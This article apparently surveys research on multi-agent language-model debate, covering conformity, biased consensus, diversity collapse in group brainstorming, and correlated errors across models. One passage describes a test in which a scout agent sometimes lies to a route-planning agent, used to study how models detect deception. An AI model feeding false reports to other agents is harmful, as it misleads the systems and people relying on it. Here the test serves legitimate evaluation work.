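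Individual agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and they gave up right answers more readily in the second round of revision than in the first. In accurate groups, there could be more changes from right to wrong simply because there are more right answers to lose. That can't explain the result for the three Mistral agents on MMLU, whose first majority was right only a third of the time. Their accuracy still fell, so the group must have been at least twice as likely to lose a right majority as to correct a wrong one. However, their final score was about what guessing among four options would give, so some of the loss may come from tied or unreadable answers.

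An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. Conformity may explain this, but the agent might also have changed its answer anyway, since a right answer that no other agent found is more likely to be a lucky guess on a hard question. Wynn and colleagues had no comparison group of agents that revised alone, which would have shown how often agents abandon right answers without seeing what others said.

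Researchers tested whether the agents were merely being agreeable by using a new prompt that promised a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and told the agents to maximize it. The agents gave up right answers about as often as under the original prompt, and in many cases more often. They may have taken agreement as evidence about the answer, in which case an instruction to be correct gave them no reason to resist it.

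Wynn and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna that better separates persuasion from majority pressure. One agent calmly stated a true answer, and another argued for a false one with confidence and emotion. A judge deciding between them had no majority to follow, yet it often chose the false answer with high confidence. However, an agent defending its own answer may be harder to persuade than a judge.

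### How much agreement comes from reading peers?

Comparing debaters with agents that revise alone shows how much of the debaters' agreement comes from reading each other's responses. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) made this comparison in *The Cost of Consensus*, using ten copies of a small model that answered and then revised their answers twice. In the debate condition, each agent read the other nine agents' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In isolated self-correction, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems. All three conditions ended with a vote.

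The questions came from GSM-Hard, which puts large, awkward numbers into grade-school problems, and from five difficult MMLU subjects. The table shows the accuracy of the final vote.

| Benchmark and model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Isolated self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
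| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate scored below isolated self-correction every time, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. By the paper's count, debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, mainly because the agents had to read so much. On MMLU, a single Qwen agent with room to check its work matched isolated self-correction at 66.7% using 619 tokens, compared with 17,401 for the debate.

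Li and colleagues found the opposite with groups of three agents, but much of debate's advantage there came from settling ties, which is less necessary in a vote among ten agents.

Bertalanič and Fortuna measure conformity by how often an agent's answer matches the most common answer among the peers it has read. When each Qwen agent saw only two random peers, the rate was 69.4% on GSM-Hard and 77.2% on MMLU. The rates rose to 73.4% and 85.5% when each agent saw all nine peers. They conclude that very little exposure is enough to cause conformity.

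But this measure seems to include agents that held the popular answer from the start. On MMLU, an average of 87.2% of the agents gave the group's most common answer in the first round, before they read anything. When agents read about unrelated questions with four options, their answers matched about 25% of the time, the rate expected by chance. The preliminary rate of 95.4% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model is ambiguous for the same reason, since stronger models tend to agree more anyway.

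Agreement with the group's most common answer is easier to interpret because it was measured for isolated agents too:

| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 58.4% | 87.2% |
| After isolated self-correction | 73.0% | about 81% |
| After debate with two visible peers | 78.4% | 81.6% |
| After debate with nine visible peers | 83.5% | 90.1% |

On GSM-Hard, more than half of the increase in agreement occurred without any contact between models. Seeing two peers added about five points on GSM-Hard and almost nothing on MMLU, while seeing nine added about ten points on GSM-Hard and nine on MMLU. Conformity seems to occur, but it is weaker and more dependent on the number of peers than the headline rates suggest.

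Debate also removed correct minority answers. After isolated self-correction, at least one Qwen agent was right on 87.7% of the MMLU questions, compared with 74.3% after debate. Some of the isolated agents' correct answers were probably guesses, but a guess can't be distinguished from knowledge once the group has dropped the answer.

Making the agents' first answers more varied didn't help much. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7 lowered initial agreement on GSM-Hard from 58.4% to 49.5%, but agreement still reached 82.5% by the end of the debate. How often agents matched their peers rose by 3.4 points on GSM-Hard and fell by 4.6 on MMLU, so the paper's claim that diversity intensifies conformity holds on only one of the two benchmarks. Debate's accuracy changed by a point or less on both.

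Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard had a different cause. Its agents abandoned right answers 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses, but they ended up agreeing less than isolated agents did (42.3% against 55.2%), whereas conformity would have made them agree more. Reading reasoning about unrelated problems also cut accuracy by 17 points, well over half of the loss in debate, so much of the damage seems to come simply from reading extra text.

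Short response limits can also make debate look worse than it is. When Ministral was limited to 350 tokens per answer on MMLU, debate scored 26.3 points below isolated self-correction because 82.2% of the debaters' final answers were cut off before stating a result. With 1,024 tokens, the gap was 3.3 points.

### Biased consensus as a threshold effect

A group may also turn a slight preference into near-unanimity. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, explains this with a model that physicists developed for magnets. Each agent chooses one of two options, scored +1 and −1, and m is the group's average score. In simplified notation, the average in the next round is

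m(t + 1) = tanh[(λk m(t) + h) / T]

Here λ is the strength of conformity, k is the number of peers each agent reads, h is the agents' own bias towards one option, and T is the noise, which Okawa equates with the sampling temperature. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

The group's behaviour changes when λk/T passes 1. With a lean of 0.05 and a temperature of 1, an isolated agent picks its preferred option 52.5% of the time. If λk is 0.5, the share of the group choosing that option settles at about 55%. If λk is 2, each majority produces a larger one in the next round, and the share reaches 97% after five rounds before settling at about 98%.

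This sharp threshold exists only in very large groups. In a debate among three to ten agents, chance differences between the first answers make agreement rise more gradually as conformity increases or noise falls. If the agents don't lean toward either option, either can win, so repeated debates may reach a different consensus each time. If they share a lean, the same option wins nearly every time, which reduces diversity between debates as well as within them.

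Okawa's controlled experiments rule out persuasion, because the agents saw the others' choices but no reasons. They chose between the letters O and I, or decided whether to assign a set of tasks to Jane or John. Neither choice had a right answer. At low temperatures, even a weak lean often ended in near-unanimity, but at higher temperatures the group stayed divided. More realistic debates followed the same pattern. At low temperatures, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano quickly concentrated their recommended investments in the United States, and GPT-3.5 judges came to favour text that GPT-3.5 had written.

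Higher agreement at lower temperatures is weak evidence for conformity by itself, since cooling also makes an isolated agent more consistent. In the formula, an agent with a lean of 0.05 and no peers picks its favourite 99% of the time at a temperature of 0.02. Growth in agreement from one round to the next is stronger evidence. Okawa's estimates of λ from the debates about Jane and John were positive for Llama and DeepSeek but negative for the GPT models. A biased consensus among those GPT agents would have to come from their own leanings, because the threshold requires a positive λ.

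Mixing different models makes the transition more gradual because they switch at different points. One may switch only when there is a clear majority, while another leans the opposite way. The average of their responses rises less steeply than any single model's, so the group can settle on partial agreement. Okawa tested this with groups of three at a temperature of 1.2. As the experimenters varied the lean, final averages ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 when all three agents used the same model, and from −0.5 to 0.2 for a group of GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek. Mixing agents with slightly different temperatures also reduced bias in the investment and judging tasks.

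### Group size can reverse a preference

In Okawa's model, a group exaggerates what its members already prefer, but groups can also do the reverse. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025; published in PNAS in 2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues had agents play a naming game. Two randomly paired agents each picked a word from a shared list and earned a reward if the words matched. The agents saw only their own recent games and didn't know they belonged to a larger population.

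NERDS (2026), Aiello's research group in Copenhagen, reports that some populations amplified a preference that individual agents already had, some developed a preference although their members were neutral, and others settled on the word their members disfavoured. The last result could occur if an agent's first choice differs from how it responds to a failed match. Testing one agent alone would not have predicted this result.

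As the population grew, the outcome always became more predictable, until the same word won almost every time. Some combinations of model and words needed only two agents to reach this point, and others needed about ten thousand. A bigger group can therefore reduce diversity between runs even if it starts with more varied answers. But the game rewards agreement, while most debate prompts ask for a correct answer, so the result is better evidence of what interaction can do than of what it usually does in debates.

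### When the right answer pulls harder

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, found that communication usually helped on questions with a right answer. The team simulated more than 10,000 communities, most of them with 32 agents that exchanged messages for eight rounds. Each message stated a position and one reason for it, and was labelled to show whether the tie between sender and recipient was friendly or unfriendly. For the questions with a right answer, the team turned 40 competition mathematics problems into choices between two answers and showed each agent the worked solution to a different problem.

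With all four models tested, wrong majorities became right more often than right majorities became wrong. El and colleagues then fitted an equation much like Okawa's, but let an agent's influence depend on whether its answer was right. The sums of their fitted coefficients show that a friendly neighbour with the right answer had 11% to 17% more influence than one with the wrong answer. Agents also moved further away from unfriendly neighbours that were wrong than from those that were right.

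That advantage is much smaller than the effect of how many neighbours hold each answer. At those strengths, eight friendly neighbours with the wrong answer would outweigh six with the right one, unless the agent's own judgement made up the difference. Better arguments can therefore change the outcome when the two sides are close in number, but they will rarely overturn a large majority.

It is also uncertain whether the arguments caused the difference. In the fitted equation, a stronger pull from correct neighbours works like a steady push towards the right answer, so an agent that solved the problem better on its second attempt would produce much the same pattern. The study had no agents that revised alone for comparison. Du and colleagues' test with the reasoning hidden is more direct evidence that reasons matter.

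El and colleagues' results may differ from Wynn and colleagues' partly because their communities usually began with weak opinions, which left many wrong or narrow majorities to correct, while GPT-4o-mini began at 94% on GSM8K. The same forces also operated where there was no correct answer. On political statements, discussion tended to move opinion to the right in three of the four models.

### When each agent holds part of the evidence

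Sometimes a group goes wrong because its members have different information but talk mainly about what they all know. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Anthropic tested it with groups of four agents that discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and together these showed that the other option was better.

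Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of 400 trials, while groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time, so a misconception about the subject can't explain the groups' failures.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) identifies three requirements for successful communication: the format must be able to carry the necessary information, the agents must select the relevant facts to send, and the recipients must use them properly. Free discussion can carry any fact, so Anthropic's groups presumably failed at selection or use. Their votes don't show which. It would be conformity if the other agents heard a decisive fact and stayed with the apparent consensus, but not if the agent holding that fact never mentioned it.

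Telling agents to trust a dissenter more would help here but could make them easier to mislead. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could catch the liar by comparing overlapping reports. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Anthropic argues that making a model more trusting or more suspicious in general would improve one of these results and worsen the other. Mythos 5 did well on both, which suggests that a model can learn to judge when to believe a lone dissenter.

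## Does discussion widen or narrow the range of ideas?

Discussion can widen the range of ideas within a session while narrowing the range of final answers across runs. Suppose three agents discuss metaphors for time, and a user runs the discussion three times. In one version, the agents agree immediately, choosing the river in the first session, the thief in the second and the weaver in the third. Each session contains only one idea, but the user receives three. In another version, the agents consider all three metaphors in every session and then choose the river. If the metaphors count as unrelated, the Vendi score within a session rises from 1 in the first version to 3 in the second, while the score across the final answers falls from 3 to 1.

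### Ten thousand research proposals

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents write more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 machine-learning topics. This is a different team from the one that defended collaborative debate. In most of the experiments, three copies of DeepSeek-V3 talked for several rounds at a temperature of 0.7, and one then wrote up the discussion as a single proposal. The team ran 50 separate sessions on each topic for each kind of group. Since each session produced one proposal, the Vendi scores measure between-run diversity. Five doctoral students judged which of two sets of proposals was more diverse, and the Vendi score matched their judgments 87% of the time.

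The groups differed in the roles that the prompts gave the agents. The table shows the Vendi score for all 20 topics pooled, the average Vendi score within a single topic, and the quality of the proposals out of 10, as judged by DeepSeek-V3 itself.

| Group | Vendi, all topics pooled | Vendi, one topic | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year PhD students | 8.08 | 2.76 | 7.88 |
| A senior leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 | 8.03 |
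| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 2.53 | 8.32 |
| Senior researchers without set roles | 5.57 | 3.09 | 7.95 |
| Experts in AI, biology and medicine | 4.65 | 2.20 | 8.50 |

Chen and colleagues emphasize scores pooled across topics, by which the junior groups' proposals are 74% more diverse than those of the interdisciplinary experts. But pooled scores also depend on how much proposals differ from one topic to another. For every 50 proposals on a single topic, the junior groups produced about 2.8 distinct ones, 25% more than the experts' roughly 2.2.

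The experts' pooled score may be low because their group always consisted of an AI researcher, a biologist and a medical researcher, even for topics like optimization. "Clinical", "biological" and "bio-inspired" were among the ten most common words in their titles. The same three fields probably kept turning up across unrelated topics because the prompt named them.

The 0.62-point gap in quality also complicates the comparison. Nearly all the proposals scored around 8, so the gap amounts to about one and a half standard deviations. That is larger than it looks next to the 74% difference in diversity, though the paper treats it as modest. The junior groups scored higher on workability (7.95 against 6.42), so their proposals were apparently less ambitious and easier to carry out.

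### Seniority or hierarchy?

The paper attributes the loss of diversity to deference. In about 61% of the sessions with a leader, collaborators opened replies with phrases like "Building on" or "Excellent point", and in fewer than 1% did they open a reply with disagreement. Collaborators also stayed closer to the leader's first statement than the PhD students did to their first speaker's, with average cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.44. In a session on reinforcement learning, the leader asked one collaborator to cover exploration and the other to cover scaling. Neither suggested another direction, and the final proposal combined the two assignments.

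However, seniority does not in itself make agents less diverse. When three equals talked without a leader and only the agents' seniority and the tone of the instructions varied, the senior groups averaged 3.02 on a single topic and the junior groups 2.89. The tone made no significant difference. The unstructured senior group in the table also has the highest single-topic score, although it ranks fourth on the pooled measure.

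That score of 3.09 is somewhat uncertain, because another comparison in the paper implies 1.66 for the same group. The lower figure matches the paper's score for GPT-5.1 in a different experiment, so it may be mislabelled. New sessions with the unstructured senior group scored 3.39 at a temperature of 0.3 and 3.45 at 1.0, which makes 3.09 more believable.

Those sessions also provide the best evidence about hierarchy. At all three temperatures, groups with a leader scored 18% to 26% lower than groups of senior equals. The absolute scores are less stable. Both kinds of group were more diverse at temperature 0.3 than at 0.7, although raising the temperature normally increases diversity. The 0.7 sessions came from an earlier batch, so something other than temperature may also have changed. The scores at the two temperatures differed by 0.3 to 0.5 points, as much as many of the differences the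 paper interprets.

### Larger groups

As groups grew from three agents to seven, diversity per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Chen and colleagues conclude that additional agents increasingly overlap with existing ones. But they calculated this ratio by dividing the Vendi score of 50 final proposals by the number of agents in each session. Each group writes only one proposal, whatever its size, so there is no reason to expect proposals from groups of seven to be more than twice as varied as those from groups of three. If group size had not affected the Vendi score, the ratio would have fallen to 0.44.

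Adding four agents raised the Vendi score from 3.09 to 3.32, with increases on 17 of the 20 topics. The range of proposals therefore widened by about 7%, a small gain for more than doubling the number of participants.

### Writing before talking

One way to protect variety is to have agents write down their ideas before they read anyone else's. This design comes from research on human groups. Alex Osborn introduced brainstorming in the 1950s to produce many ideas without judging them, as *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) recounts. Later experiments found that groups produced fewer ideas than individuals, the opposite of what Osborn believed. In 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe identified production blocking as a main cause, meaning that people can't think of new ideas while listening to someone else's. The nominal group technique avoids this by having members write alone,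 share their ideas in turn, discuss them and then vote, the four stages that *MDTeamGPT* (2025) lists. Private voting also reduces conformity, according to *Documentless Assessments Using Nominal Group Interviews* (2026), because nobody knows how the others will vote.

Only part of this reasoning applies to language models. Copies of a model can write at the same time, so they need not block one another. They may still fix on the first idea they read, and writing their own ideas before reading others' could prevent that. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) applies this approach to question answering, with a protocol that has each agent draft its own solution and then limits communication.

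Chen and colleagues adapted the technique to a five-round session:

1. Each agent writes its ideas without seeing the others'.
2. In the second and third rounds, the agents other than the leader discuss them, with every contribution visible.
3. The leader joins the discussion in the fourth round.
4. In the fifth round, the group produces its proposal.

Within a session, groups that wrote first began with more varied contributions than groups that used the paper's default discussion, as intended. The results between runs are less encouraging. The table compares scores, averaged within a single topic, for write-first sessions, the default discussion, and a version in which agents take turns and see the whole conversation.

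| Agents | Default discussion | Taking turns | Writing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, senior researchers | 3.09 | 3.13 | 2.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3, PhD students | 2.76 | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| GPT-5.1, interdisciplinary experts | 1.66 | 2.82 | 2.53 |

Writing first does not have the highest score in any of the three rows. With the senior agents, it scored below taking turns on all 20 topics. With GPT-5.1, it scored much higher than the default discussion but still below taking turns. The default scores for DeepSeek-V3 may come from different batches, so the comparison between the last two columns is more reliable. That comparison contradicts the paper's conclusion that writing first consistently yields higher diversity.

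One possible explanation is that copies of a model writing alone produce a varied set of ideas, but much the same set in every session. When agents take turns, the first speaker's idea influences everything after it, so a chance difference at the start can lead the session to different ideas.

### Splitting the group

The same team tried dividing the agents into subgroups. In each round, a program randomly assigns the agents to subgroups, and they see only what members of their own subgroup write. Ideas can still spread because the subgroups change every round. At the end, a leader reads the last few rounds and writes the final answer.

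Diversity within these sessions recovered midway, and in the later rounds the agents kept criticizing one another more than in the default discussion, as measured by a language model that rated how far each contribution challenged the one before it. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, however, the final proposals were less diverse when the agents worked in subgroups. The paper suggests that coordination may disrupt a reasoning model's own deliberation. But it acknowledges that the agents' personas also differed between the conditions in this comparison, so the subgroups may not have caused the drop.

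Diversity could also grow within ordinary sessions. The average distance between ideas increased from round to round, even as the group's overall direction settled. A single transcript would show the range of ideas widening, but another session on the same topic might have widened into the same area.

Group discussion can also improve individual ideas without making a set of them more varied. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes VirSci, a simulated scientific community that reportedly scored higher on novelty than a single-agent system and did best with eight members and five rounds. Novelty is usually scored one idea at a time, so a system could score well while proposing similar ideas on every run.

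### Standard debate against single answers

These experiments mostly compare one kind of group with another, so they don't show whether agents would have produced more variety without any discussion. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without discussion on four sets of creative tasks. The tasks were proposing a scientific idea based on a keyword (LiveIdeaBench), writing argumentative essays, creative writing, and improvising solutions to practical problems, such as clearing up sawdust without a vacuum cleaner.

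The standard debate followed Du and colleagues' procedure, with five copies of a model and two rounds of revision, but added a judge. The judge was the same model, and it chose the best final answer. For comparison, the team also collected single answers, answers that an agent had revised alone, and the judge's choice among five independent answers. They ran each method 15 times per prompt. The table shows the results for LiveIdeaBench, where a much larger model scored quality out of 100.

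| Method | Qwen3-8B quality | Qwen3-8B Vendi | Gemma-3-12B quality | Gemma-3-12B Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 66.5 | 2.54 | 75.3 | 2.69 |
| Revised alone | 69.7 | 2.59 | 81.8 | 2.72 |
| Best of five answers | 67.2 | 2.58 | 76.3 | 2.66 |
| Standard debate | 74.0 | 2.47 | 82.5 | 2.44 |

Debate improved the answers but made them less varied. Across four models and four benchmarks, standard debate scored lower on diversity than single answers in all 16 comparisons. The median loss was about 3%. The drop was small for Qwen and largest, at 15%, for a small Llama model on LiveIdeaBench.

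Diversity likely fell because the agents read each other's answers. Choosing the best of five independent answers hardly changed diversity, so the judge did not cause the drop. This judge looked for the best idea, whereas a plurality vote would have favoured the most common one. Revising alone did not usually reduce diversity either.

With Gemma on LiveIdeaBench, an agent revising alone also achieved most of debate's gain in quality without losing variety. But the scores may understate debate's advantage. When the larger model compared pairs of answers, debate won 55.6% of its comparisons against the other methods, and solo revision won 26.7%.

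More discussion raised quality but further reduced diversity, as measured by the Vendi score. As the number of revision rounds with Qwen rose from one to five, quality on LiveIdeaBench increased from 69.9 to 78.0 and the Vendi score fell from 2.54 to 2.38. Increasing the group from three agents to seven added only 0.6 points of quality and lowered the Vendi score from 2.54 to 2.42. Even with five different models, debate produced a lower Vendi score than taking the best of five independent answers from the same models (3.29 compared with 3.41).

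Nguyen and colleagues report that diversity within standard debates falls from round to round, whereas Chen and colleagues saw it grow. Different instructions may explain these results. In the standard debate, each agent rewrites its whole answer, and the prompt tells it to combine the best elements of the other ideas. Five agents that follow this instruction will end up with similar answers even if none of them conforms to the majority. In an open discussion, by contrast, an agent only has to add something to the conversation.

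The narrowing also disappeared when the agents took turns, each reading the answers that others had already given in the current round. With Qwen, the Vendi scores were 2.54 on LiveIdeaBench and 1.52 on the practical problems, the same as for single answers. Quality was about two points higher on both than in the standard debate. The gains in diversity are close to the variation between sets of runs, but they fit the results for DeepSeek-V3's senior groups and GPT-5.1, where taking turns also did best.

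### Keeping the agents apart

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, Creative-MAD, makes two changes to the standard debate:

- Each agent has a fixed thinking style, which the prompt repeats in every round. The five styles are analytical, emotional, critical, analogical and practical.
- Each agent reads only the two answers that differ most from its own. A program embeds all five answers after each round and selects the two with the lowest cosine similarity.

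On LiveIdeaBench, Creative-MAD raised the Vendi score from 2.47 to 3.04 with Qwen and from 2.44 to 3.51 with Gemma. It also produced the most diverse answers of any method on the other three benchmarks. Gemma's quality score was almost unchanged at 82.2, while Qwen's fell from 74.0 to 71.5, still well above the score for a single answer. In a small human study, annotators judged Creative-MAD's answers more diverse than standard debate's on 35 of 40 prompts. They rated Creative-MAD's quality higher on nine prompts and standard debate's higher on ten, and called the other 21 a tie.

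With the thinking styles in place, showing each agent two random answers achieved about 70% as much improvement over standard debate as showing it the two most distant from its own. Qwen scored 2.75 when each agent read the two answers most like its own, 2.88 with two chosen at random and 3.04 with the two most distant. Giving the agents professions, such as lawyer or doctor, and letting them read every answer brought the score only to 2.58.

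The study did not test the thinking styles without a debate, so it's unclear whether Creative-MAD gets its variety from the discussion or from the five different prompts. Prompting for single answers, each with a randomly chosen style, might produce as much variety with much less computation.

Even with these changes, the range of ideas remained limited. The team split the 15 runs on each prompt into three sets of five to calculate the Vendi score, so the maximum score was 5. On LiveIdeaBench, five runs yielded the equivalent of about three distinct ideas with Qwen and three and a half with Gemma. On the practical problems, they yielded fewer than two with either model.

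These figures depend on the embedding model. With a different one, the same Qwen outputs scored 1.86 for Creative-MAD and 1.63 for standard debate. Creative-MAD scored highest with all five embedding models tested. The narrowing under standard debate is less certain, since Qwen's debates scored slightly higher for diversity than its single answers with one of the five models (2.36 against 2.33).

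Some of the additional variety came from answers that didn't do what the prompt required. One task was to explain how to carry an antique lamp using a backpack, a pair of socks, a t-shirt and bubble wrap. Creative-MAD produced a meditation on the relationship between object and container and never explained how to carry the lamp. It also wrote a short essay about haiku when the task was to write one.

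### Do agents have to disagree for runs to differ?

Nguyen and colleagues claim that a fall in within-session diversity necessarily lowers between-run diversity, so that keeping the agents different is a necessary condition for getting different final answers. Their proof has three steps:

1. As agents in a session become more alike, the judge has a narrower range of answers to choose from.
2. The chosen answers therefore become more similar across sessions.
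3. As they do, the Vendi score of the final answers approaches 1.

The first and third steps are sound, but the second doesn't follow from the first. Narrowing within each session makes the final answers alike across sessions only if every session narrows to the same ideas.

Discussion can reduce diversity within a session without reducing it across repeated runs. For example, if five agents each write a draft and then all adopt one chosen at random, diversity within the session falls to its minimum. But the final answer is still one of the model's ordinary first drafts, so answers vary across runs just as much as single answers do.

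The effect of discussion on the range of ideas depends on how the group reaches agreement. Suppose a model uses the river metaphor in 70% of its drafts and the thief metaphor in the other 30%. The table shows three ways five agents might agree. For each, it gives the Vendi score that the final answers would approach over many runs if the two metaphors count as unrelated.

| Rule for agreeing | Vendi within a session at the end | Runs that end with the river | Vendi between runs |
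|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a random draft | 1 | 70% | 1.84 |
| Adopt the most common draft | 1 | 84% | 1.56 |
| Always move to the river | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The agents agree completely in all three cases, so diversity within a session can't explain the differences between runs. The proof also has to assume that discussion draws separate sessions towards the same answers more strongly than the model's own preferences already do.

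Another experiment with the naming game, which rewards paired agents for choosing the same word, shows that this assumption can fail. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game 40 times with each of four models, using 24 agents and two possible names, Q and M. Agents had no significant preference for either name at the start, and every run ended in agreement.

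| Model | Runs that settled on M | Runs that settled on Q | Vendi between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 14 | 1.91 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 4 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 0 | 1 |

The Vendi scores here are calculated from the counts, treating the two names as unrelated. Claude populations kept nearly all of the possible variety between runs, while populations of the newer Llama models kept none. The variety also depended on which words the agents chose between. When Llama 3 agents chose between F and J, 24 runs settled on F and 16 on J. These results show that agents can agree completely within every run and still reach different outcomes across runs, but they don't measure how often debates about ideas end in the same place.

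Some evidence suggests that repeated rewriting pulls texts towards a common point. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 texts along chains of 50 model instances and measured how well each text's starting properties predicted its final ones. A weak relationship means that the chains ended in a similar place wherever they began. The pull was stronger when the instructions were open-ended, such as to take inspiration from the text, than when agents had to rephrase it without changing its meaning. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) also reports convergence, with differences between runs from five random seeds more than halving over ten generations. But the telephone study measured positivity, toxicity, reading difficulty and length, and stories with different plots can match on all four.

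Nguyen and colleagues' own results suggest that standard debate usually pulls separate sessions only weakly toward the same idea. The between-run Vendi score, which would be close to 1 if every session had converged on one idea, typically stayed within a few percent of the score for single answers, even though the agents within each session had grown more alike. The answers that different sessions settled on must therefore mostly have been about as varied as the model's independent answers.

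## Do different models, personas or settings make the group more diverse?

In most of the debates described so far, the agents were copies of one model, so they tended to make the same mistakes. Different models should have fewer mistakes in common. Suppose two models each get 30% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 9% of questions, and on the rest at least one of them has the right answer. If their errors overlap completely, both are wrong on 30%, and the second model adds nothing. In general, if each model has an error rate e and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of questions that both get wrong is

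e² + ρe(1 − e)

A correlation of 0.4 would make that share about 17%.

Giving the agents different personas (roles described in the prompt) or different sampling temperatures takes fewer resources than running several models. Either change can make a group look more varied, but it helps correct mistakes only if the agents make different mistakes.

### How much do models' errors overlap?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice exam questions that both got wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards.

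| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues' regression on Helm implies that two models share a wrong answer 52% of the time if both are one standard deviation below average accuracy, and 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation above it. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of cases, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

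Even independent readers would share more wrong answers than chance predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the overlap. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer count as sharing an error, and this happens more often with accurate models.

More recent models show a similar pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as between different versions of Gemini (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. If each judge erred 30% of the time, two leading models would both be wrong on 18% of questions, while a leading model and an open-weight one would both be wrong on 10.5%. The gap was smaller on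 a second benchmark, and the weaker judge in a mixed pair may make more errors, which would reduce the benefit.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher figure for forecasts. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites for human forecasters. The 0.77 probably overstates the models' shared faults, because if an error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

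### Mixture-of-Agents and Self-MoA

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) made an influential case for mixing models. In its method, several models answer a prompt and an aggregator model combines their answers into a new one, a process that can repeat in layers. With six open-weight models and three layers, it scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, higher than GPT-4o. In this benchmark, a GPT-4-based judge compares each response with one from GPT-4.

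In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the gain came from using different models. They replaced the six models with six samples from the strongest one, WizardLM-2-8x22B (Self-MoA). With two layers and the same aggregator, Self-MoA scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the mixture. On their own, WizardLM scored 53.1% and the six models averaged 37%, so the mixture's aggregator received much weaker answers on average.

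The team then tried three smaller models that specialized in general knowledge, code and mathematics. On each subject's benchmark, six samples from the best model for that subject beat all 13 mixtures they tested. But choosing that model requires knowing in advance which one suits the question. When they used the same model for all three benchmarks and averaged the scores, two of the mixtures beat Self-MoA, but only by 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points, which are tiny margins, especially for the best two of 13 attempts.

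To separate quality from variety, Li, Lin and colleagues fitted an equation to about 70 combinations of models and temperatures on each benchmark:

t = αq + βd + γ

Here t is the final accuracy, q is the average accuracy of the models supplying answers, and d is the Vendi score of those answers, with q and d measured in standard deviations. Quality and diversity both improved accuracy, but quality had the larger effect. Its coefficient, α, was 1.4 times the diversity coefficient, β, on general knowledge, 1.7 times on mathematics and 3.2 times on code. These ratios depend on the models in the pool. Quality will explain most of the result when the models differ widely in ability, while diversity can explain more of it when they are equally good.

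### Beating the average member or the best one

For numerical forecasts, the trade between quality and variety follows exactly from an identity that Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published in 1994. If B models give forecasts p₁ to p_B with average p̄, and the outcome y is 1 or 0, then

(p̄ − y)² = (1/B) Σ (p_b − y)² − (1/B) Σ (p_b − p̄)²

When a group averages its members' forecasts, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose an event happens after one model gave it a 90% chance and another gave it 50%. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The combined forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, which is lower than that average but much higher than the first model's error.

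If the first model is always better, using it alone is better than mixing. If the two models' errors are swapped on the next question, each model has an average error of 0.13 over both questions, while the mixture has a lower error of 0.09. Mixing therefore helps when different models are better on different questions, but the benefit of their disagreement has to make up for any loss in average quality.

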